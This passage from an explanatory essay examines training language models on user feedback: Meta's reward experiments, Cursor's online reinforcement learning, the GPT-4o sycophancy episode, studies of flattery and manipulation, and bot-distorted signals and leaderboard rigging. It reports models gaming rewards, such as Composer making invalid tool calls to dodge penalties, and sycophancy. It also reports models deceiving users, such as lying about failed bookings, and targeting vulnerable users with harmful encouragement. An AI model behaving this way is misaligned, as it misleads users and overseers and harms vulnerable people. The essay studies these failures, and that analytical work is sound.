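The other rewards didn't prevent needless goodbyes either, because each reward had its own set of prompts and the helpfulness model never scored replies to the heart prompts. Han and colleagues suggest counting a high heart score only if the reply also scores well for helpfulness. That seems right, since a helpfulness model should give a goodbye a high score when the user is leaving and a low one when the user has just arrived.

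Reward hacking was visible only at the larger weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled at the smaller one. Both versions ended their replies with a question such as "How can I help you further?" about half as often as the untouched version. The hack seems to have grown steadily with the weight and become obvious to a human reader only near the larger value.

### CharacterFlywheel: a reward that stopped predicting engagement

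Meta's social chatbots, which let people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, have a longer record. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, eight of them released to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. After each release, the team collected new conversations, updated the reward models and trained the next version. They compared each new version with the current one for seven days, usually sending 10% of traffic to each.

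The team measured engagement breadth, which is the average share of days on which a user was active, and engagement depth, which is the amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, among users who were active at all. The table also gives the reward model's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which it scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. The team calculated this rate separately for prompts from the public and from internal testers.

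| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

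Six of the eight versions improved both measures according to the figures Nie and colleagues report, although they write that seven did. Breadth fell slightly in V8, well within the margin of error, and depth fell in V12. Some of the gains came from image features rather than better training on rewards. V9 introduced image generation on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, and the team attributes V10's gain mainly to images that the chatbot offers unprompted.

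A week is also a short time for an A/B test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users adapt their prompts to a model's earlier replies, so the two groups gradually stop asking the same things. The paper traces both reward hacking and novelty effects to this process. For example, someone who gets a flirtatious reply may begin to flirt, and flirtatious conversations may run longer regardless of the quality of the next reply. A test can also underrate a new version, because users need time to discover what it does better.

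V12 was the version that failed, even though the reward model scored its replies above V11's on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest figure of any version. People who used V12 used it less than before, and on internal prompts the reward model scored V11 higher. The team concluded that training had pushed V12 towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable, and that V12 had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model.

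They then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that V13 to V15 stayed within this limit, but their figures put V14 at 68.1% on user prompts, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of all the versions. V11 also exceeded the limit and did well. Elsewhere, their report gives the limit as 70%.

The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign in this data. It was 27 points for V12, and the next largest was 11, for V14. Eight versions are too few to give either rule much support. But there is a reason to check for disagreement, since a reply that exploits a quirk of the reward model on one set of prompts may have no advantage on another. Everitt and colleagues gave this reason for observing a reward from more than one place.

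The reward model in this episode had learned from trained annotators' preferences, the signal this team trusted most. V12 shows that even this signal became unreliable when optimized hard enough, so the episode is not evidence against user signals in particular.

The team nonetheless gives V12's failure as one reason for not optimising user signals directly. The other reason is that they found four biases in models that predict those signals. Three were described above: thumbs-ups seldom go to clarifying questions, they cluster at friendly goodbyes, and the balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses. The fourth is that the models' predictions depended too much on the mood of earlier messages. If someone has been laughing for five turns, a thumbs-up is likely whatever the chatbot says next.

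That fourth bias makes such a model look better than it is. Mood predicts reactions well across different conversations. In training, however, the candidate replies to a prompt all follow the same conversation, so mood can't distinguish between them. The choice depends on whatever else the model has learned, which may be only a preference for exclamation marks. The heart model at Meta AI may have the same problem. It ranked a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time, but the two replies came from different conversations.

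Nie and colleagues tried five user signals and kept two: whether the user continues and whether the user gives a thumbs-up. The two signals help select training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, the reward models score them, and the best one joins the training set if its score passes a threshold. The next version of the model learns to imitate the chosen replies. The team leaves the user signals out of the reinforcement learning that follows.

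Repeated training can amplify a habit even when the habit isn't rewarded. In one test, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before passing them to the reward model, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models copy the style of the conversation so far, and earlier versions had filled the training conversations with emojis. If a team trains each version on conversations with the previous one, a small reward hack in one release can become the normal style of the next.

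Fresh conversations are still valuable. When the team trained the same model on prompts from users of the latest version instead of older prompts, depth was 10.6% higher. Cursor has taken this idea much further.

### Cursor: code that people accept and keep

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Many suggestions are wrong because nobody could know what the programmer is about to do. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

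In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward will show exactly the suggestions above that threshold. The reward in the product is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion. Without a term like this, the model could earn a high reward by suggesting only closing brackets.

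Here there is no reward model at all. The user's response is the reward, and training uses it through the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

In the formula, $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the suggestion, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ makes that suggestion. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward $J$. The right side is an average that Cursor can estimate from its logs. Changing the weights in this direction makes each suggestion more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. The average has to be over suggestions made by the current model, so Cursor needs new logs after each update. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

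The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to reject. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Having fewer suggestions to reject helps programmers, but it doesn't mean the model found more useful things to suggest.

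An outside team, RLinf, has tried the method with an AI judge instead of real users. In its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the judge scored each completion from 0 to 10, and a small model's average rose from 4.5 to 6.9. Because the judge supplied both the training reward and the final score, the experiment shows that the training raises the reward it optimizes but does not verify Cursor's figures.

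By March 2026 Cursor was applying the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for any serious decline, and releases the result. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error, and the faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction, given what Chai found when it slowed its chatbot down by a second.

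Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards, both of which exploited cases that the reward treated as neutral. The first involved tool calls, the commands through which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call effectively earns 0. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

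Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Some questions are welcome, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't describe the change.

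Tab is designed to receive a reward of zero when it suggests nothing, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. Composer's users have asked for a piece of work, so doing nothing is a failure and a reward of zero is too high.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object. But according to the post, the company's own monitoring caught the surplus of questions, not its users. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition but of little help, since the two hacks happened because the reward failed to capture what users wanted.

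### Why some teams train on the signal and others only select with it

Cursor and the Meta AI team optimised user signals directly, while the CharacterFlywheel team used them only to choose training examples. The Meta AI team's method also involved choosing training examples, since it generated four replies, picked the best and trained the model on it. The main differences are that the Meta AI team chose by predicted hearts alone on a share of the prompts, and repeated the process for thousands of steps against the same reward model. The CharacterFlywheel team used two user signals as additional scores in a ranking, which it did once for each version.

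A post on the forum LessWrong, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, goes further and argues that releasing a version only if it does well in a live test is a kind of reinforcement learning, because updates that improve the metric are kept and others are dropped. If so, CharacterFlywheel optimises engagement whatever its reward models contain, and its annotators were in any case judging which reply was more engaging. The logic is sound, but eight releases involve only eight such decisions, which is far less pressure than the roughly 10,000 training steps in the Meta AI run.

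The teams may have made different choices because some signals are closer than others to a result that somebody can check. This explanation fits Cursor well. Tab exists to predict what the programmer will do next, so an accepted suggestion very nearly meets that goal. An edit that survives in the code has usually been used or tested to some extent, although it may also survive because nobody read it. The explanation can't account for the Meta AI team's decision to optimise for hearts. A heart has no comparable link to a checkable result, and the team knew that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

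How hard each team optimised the signal better explains the difference between the two Meta teams. Han and colleagues gave the heart reward a small weight alongside two other rewards, in a single experiment with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. At a weight of 0.3 the reward was already producing farewells, and they write that such hacks "put a hard limit" on how far they optimise. CharacterFlywheel covers a series of production models, and each version's habits pass into the next one's training data. Both teams found much the same bias towards goodbyes, and both reports fit the view that a little direct optimisation raises the signal but does some harm, and that a lot would be unwise. But Cursor optimises harder than either team, with no planned end, so the amount of optimisation can't be the whole explanation.

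Cursor can do this partly because it can find its mistakes quickly. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor can correct a faulty reward the same day. CharacterFlywheel released a new version about once a month. Cursor could release nearly 200 versions of Composer in the 41 days between V12 and V13. Harm from needless farewells would take even longer to appear, because it would show up as people not returning in later weeks. The reported results of the heart experiment don't include this measure.

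Chai's founder told the podcast and newsletter Latent Space that the company had cut its wait for retention results from 30 days to about three hours. A three-hour test can't measure whether users come back the next month, so it must rely on a faster signal that predicts this, and that signal could itself be hacked.

Fast feedback only helps if it reveals the model's errors. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications to attract people to videos. Clicks are plentiful and arrive quickly, but the team decided against reinforcement learning for now and uses its reward model only to choose among candidate notifications. Clicks rise sharply when a notification mentions a pop idol or a specific number, and the team feared that a model trained on clicks would start inventing such details. The click data would not reveal this, because a click counts the same whether or not the notification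 is true. With Composer, by contrast, a false claim about the code is likely to lead to a broken program and an annoyed reply.

Another possible explanation, and a more ordinary one, is that user signals added more to some teams' existing training than to others'. The CharacterFlywheel team already had a reward for engagement, built from annotators' judgements, and it correlated highly with their models for continuing and for thumbs-ups. Optimising those signals directly would have added their biases and not much new information. The Meta AI team's existing rewards measured helpfulness and safety, so hearts added information those rewards lacked. Cursor could train on simulated programming tasks but had no good simulation of the programmer.

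Five systems from three companies are too few to separate these explanations, especially because Cursor has both the most checkable signal and the fastest feedback. Cursor's own plans may provide a better test. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work alone for hours at a time. This will make feedback rarer, but they hope it will also make it clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* already describes how hard it is to work out which part of a run earned the reward when the run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Training a chatbot on retention poses the same problem.

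## Flattery and manipulation as ways to win approval

Training on approval can produce a worse adviser even when every user is real and attentive, because users can't always tell when advice is poor. A programmer who accepts bad code usually finds out when the program fails, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner has no such test. If the answer is yes, they may sincerely press thumbs-up and never learn that the advice was bad.

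### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had realised something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

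OpenAI wrote that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o's training combined several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

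OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose it scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.08. The candid reply stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but all three put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, and training then makes flattery more likely.

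The checks before launch gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

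The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A rise in thumbs-ups would show only that the training had worked. The expert testers' judgments were not part of the training signal, so these testers were the closest OpenAI had to the safe observation point that Everitt and colleagues recommend.

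OpenAI could observe directly how the released model behaved, what the update contained, what the tests showed and why it went ahead. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI calls this an "early assessment", in which the changes "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have tested its explanation by training the same model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two, but in neither post does it report such an experiment or state how much weight the new reward had. It is also unclear how much OpenAI had relied on thumbs data before, since it describes the data in the earlier post as a regular part of training. The episode is good evidence that approval failed as a test of the model, but weaker evidence that approval caused the problem.

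OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Some updates would first go to users who volunteered to give feedback. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs data, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

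### Do people reward an adviser for agreeing?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to advice of this kind. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorse what a user has done. One of their datasets contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. In an example from HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), someone had hung bags of rubbish from a tree because a park had no bins. Reddit readers said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

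In the experiments that followed, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the person asking. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their behaviour.

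In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeable model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, but they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to consult it again. The effects on judgement were larger for imagined conflicts, where conviction rose by 43% in one study and 62% in another. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

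A 9% difference in rated quality is only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but even a small difference can affect training that picks the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. If agreement adds half a point in most conversations, it will determine which reply is picked in many cases where the scores are close, and the model will learn to agree.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't separate how much agreement raised people's conviction from how much criticism lowered it. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, as they explain in the 2025 preprint of the same study. Some participants may therefore have been right, and becoming surer of it would not have been a mistake. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if Reddit's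 readers judged them correctly.

These results also cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If people return more often to a model that takes their side, a reward for retention would favour sycophancy too. The experiments measured only whether people said they would return, right after one conversation, and some might change their minds if the quarrel got worse. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that none of the companies commented directly on the study, though OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their recent work to reduce sycophancy.

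### Training on users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, whereas Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings. Many of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

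They built four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and approves of replies that support it. In the second, a user asks for a flight or similar booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. In the third, a user is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, and gives better ratings later in the conversation after going ahead. In the fourth, a user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion. One language model wrote the 128,000 opening situations, and other models played the users.

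The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current version, picked out those with especially good or bad feedback, and used them to update the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad and needs no preference pairs. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

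Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot began encouraging drug use, theft and violence. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or suggest that the user might not want to travel in such bad weather. The chatbot that advised undecided users left out the harmful consequences, and the political one agreed strongly with even extreme views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

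Not everyone who confides in a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers repeated that experiment with users who mostly approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details about their character and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them.

Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve of caution and two approve of encouragement. A model that cautions everyone earns 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart and encourages only those two earns all 100. Training doesn't reward it for treating the two vulnerable users well, because the other 98 never see those conversations. The developer's dashboard shows approval rising from 98% to 100%, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

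In a further test, the model learned to target gameable users from subtle cues, even when their descriptions did not say that they were gullible. A chatbot that remembers details about a user from earlier conversations would have more cues to use. Paid raters offer some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

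Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples from publicly available safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

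They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations that looked harmful before they entered the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

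Standard tests could not reliably detect the problem or confirm that it had been fixed. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. A general test is unlikely to contain the details that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to examine conversations that resemble the training data.

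Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected harmful behavior and instructed the simulated users in ways that rewarded it. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are or how strongly they would react in real life. The researchers argue that a small minority is enough. They did not test this on real people because repeated deployment would have been costly and, in these settings, possibly unethical. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human judges about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general claim that such training can teach models to mislead people, but not the claim that models learn to target susceptible users.

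### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and picked the one they preferred.

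El and Zou trained the models to imitate the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages per task for false or otherwise harmful content. The results for text feedback were as follows.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False content before training | False content after |
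|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, although nobody had asked the audience to reward it. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

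The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" figure is how many percentage points the win rate was above 50%. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three or four more deceptive pitches out of 1,024, which is very little evidence for a claim about markets. For elections, the abstract also pairs one model's gain with the other's harms. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and 188.6% more disinformation, do come from the same model, whose false posts rose from about 17 to about 49.

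The harms that appeared also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, income and similar attributes instead of by a biography. As before, the models became more popular, and misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased on average. False election claims did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

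El and Zou tested one of the models on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to those of the untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This supports using simulated shoppers to predict which pitch will appeal. But these people never received the product, so they could not find out that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims, and in a shop they can also leave bad reviews.

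### Telling warmth from harm

Users may have good reasons to prefer a sympathetic answer, since comfort is a benefit in itself. Someone who has just lost a job may want encouragement more than a review of their performance. A developer who discounts a thumbs-up because the reply was kind overrules adults' judgment of their own conversations. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research in which users in mental-health contexts found validating, kind chatbots a positive experience. It also cites a finding that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. A reward for continued conversation would favour both kind validation and the endorsement of delusions.

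How much agreement is too much also depends on what role the chatbot is meant to play. Meng (2026), in the *Science* letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that rewards based on user preference predictably produce sycophancy, but raises questions about how to interpret the experiments. Cheng and colleagues concede in their response that any single human comparison is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. Friends might be more inclined than strangers to take the user's side, or more willing to tell an unwelcome truth because they will have to live with the consequences.

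One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments separated warmth from agreement. Its 804 participants read replies that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The warm style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how highly they rated the reply, or how much they wanted to return. Endorsement changed all four. This suggests that people were rewarding the endorsement, and that a developer could keep a friendly manner without it. However, the experiment used single written replies to imagined conflicts and might have missed a small effect of style.

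The preference for agreement is also probably uninformed. Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "honest", which suggests that some took the flattery for an impartial judgment rather than enjoying it and discounting it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, told HealthDay that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

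Better evidence would come from cases where the right answer is known. A supportive adviser should agree with people who are in the right and disagree, however gently, with those who are not. Suppose one chatbot agrees with 90% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong, while another agrees with 95% and 85%. The second may well get more thumbs-ups, but users can learn almost nothing from its agreement. A developer could also describe the same quarrel from each side and see whether the model tells both people they did nothing wrong.

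Researchers would then need to follow people for weeks, comparing those who received warm agreement, warm criticism or no advice. They could ask whether participants apologised, whether the relationship recovered and how the other person saw it. Participants could also rate the original advice again once they knew the outcome. If ratings of the agreeable advice held up and relationships did no worse, the first thumbs-up would be a fair sign of benefit. If both declined, it would have measured only how the advice felt at the time. The researchers should report results for vulnerable users separately, as well as the overall average, since Williams and colleagues' model behaved well with 98% of its users.

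## Bots, fake accounts and coordinated voters

The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave sincere ratings, even when the advice was bad for them. Some of the feedback in a chatbot's logs reflects no such judgement, because a program can open an account, send a prompt and tap a heart. One person may also run hundreds of accounts, or a group may agree beforehand how to vote. The harm depends on how common genuine feedback is, as well as on the number of bots.

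### Who produces false signals

Much of the fraud is done for money. In click fraud, a website owner who is paid for each click on an advertisement uses software to do the clicking, or a company uses software to click on a rival's advertisements until the rival's budget runs out. Music services pay for plays, so fraudsters automate listening. Sellers who control many accounts also offer fake likes, followers or reviews by the thousand to anyone who wants to look popular.

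Users normally earn nothing from a heart on a chatbot's reply, so the financial motive for faking engagement is weaker for chatbots. It would be stronger if an app paid creators by the number of conversations their characters attract. People may also manipulate votes without being paid. A company gains publicity when its model climbs a public ranking, a propagandist may want a chatbot to repeat a false claim, and pranksters may agree to upvote the rudest replies as a joke.

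Some false signals involve no deceit. A crawler, a program that collects web pages for a search engine or an AI company, opens pages that nobody is reading, and a simple visitor count will include these visits. AI agents that browse on behalf of real people are harder to classify. If someone asks an agent to find a cheap hotel, it may open forty pages in a minute. The person does want a hotel, but the time the agent spent on each page doesn't show which page was useful.

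Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) estimates that automated programs produced more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (Ticong, 2026) reports that malicious bots alone made up 40%, up from 37%. Imperva sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in high figures. Its estimate also covers the web in general, where most bots never encounter a feedback button. A chatbot that requires a login may have a far smaller share of bots, but even a small share can be enough to corrupt the reward signal.

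Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to streaming services and had bots play them billions of times. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and that a federal judge sentenced him on 6 October 2026. He must pay back almost $8.1 million. When prosecutors charged him, they put his takings at over $10 million (Fortune, 2024).

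In an October 2017 email to himself, quoted in the indictment, Smith estimated that the bots could produce 661,440 plays a day and $1,207,128 a year, according to Music Business Worldwide. At half a cent per play, the fraud needed an enormous number of plays to make money. The streaming services check for high volume, and a sudden jump in plays of one song would have attracted attention, so Smith needed more songs. To get around the anti-fraud policies, he told his associates, "We need to get a TON of songs fast."

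An American's scheme to stream his own AI-generated songs with bots worked for years. In April 2023, the bots used family plans on YouTube Music to play his songs 80.9 million times, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue got 9.3 million plays on such plans, according to the prosecutors' statement in Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. But if he spread those plays over 200,000 songs, each song got only about 400 that month, which would look ordinary.

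### Why rare signals are the most fragile

Bots that receive 0.1% of a chatbot's replies can supply about half of its positive labels. Suppose the chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies, and bots react with a heart to all 1,000 that they receive. If real users react with a heart to 0.1% of the other 999,000, about the rate that Han and colleagues found at Meta AI, they add 999 hearts, for a total of 1,999.

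More generally, if bots receive a share $b$ of the replies and react with probability $c$, while people react with probability $r$, the false share of the positive labels is

$$f = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)\,r}$$

The result depends heavily on $r$. If people reacted to 10% of replies instead of 0.1%, there would be 99,900 genuine hearts, and the same 1,000 false ones would make up about 1% of the total.

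Bots distort a two-way vote much less. If 999,000 people split evenly between answers A and B, and 1,000 bots all choose A, A gets 500,500 of the million votes, or 50.05%. A reward model trained on those votes would learn almost exactly what it would have learned without the bots.

The effect of fake hearts on the reward model depends on which replies receive them. Suppose users send hearts to one kind of reply at a rate of 0.2% and to the rest at 0.1%. Bots that react evenly across all topics raise these rates to about 0.3% and 0.2%, so the better replies still rank higher, but by a smaller ratio. Bots that focus on one topic do more damage. If 10,000 genuine replies mention a certain brand and earn ten hearts, and bots add 1,000 conversations about that brand with a heart in each, the rate for such replies rises from 0.1% to 1,010 in 11,000, or 9.2%. The reward model will then overestimate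 the chance that such a reply pleases users by a factor of about ninety.

An A/B test offers some protection, because bots that arrive at random end up in both groups, but they still make the measured percentage gain smaller. If bots had added 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to both groups in Han and colleagues' experiment, doubling the baseline, the measured gain would have been 14% instead of 28%.

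Bots can most easily swamp the signals with the clearest meaning, such as hearts and thumbs-ups, because people rarely give them. Rare negative signals have the same weakness. A few accounts that press thumbs-down on every correct refusal could outvote everyone who does so sincerely.

### Careless votes and rigged votes on leaderboards

A ranking of many models is more sensitive than a single two-way vote, because very small differences in score can decide the order. The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. A high rank is good publicity, and researchers also use the votes to train and test reward models.

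In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) examined how careless voters might affect the ranking. They took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated them as correct and replaced 10% with random choices. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. With 64 models, the gaps between neighbouring scores are so small that random votes can change the order. Together, the three models also appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so chance had a large influence on each. Zhao and colleagues also report shifts of up to five places from hostile votes.

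The 10% figure is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues know of no study of how visitors to such sites behave, and they see no reliable way to spot careless votes afterwards, because they look like honest disagreement. To show how common such disagreement is, they had four committed computer science students compare models' answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. The students' agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed people who disagree with the majority would have removed some of these students. Zhao and colleagues think it more promising to compare each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people agree more about models than about single answers.

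To rig votes deliberately, an attacker must know which model wrote which answer, and this is easy to work out. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple software to recognise a target model by the words it uses, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. Using a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes, they then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to have written one of the answers. In the table, an interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not they vote.

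| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
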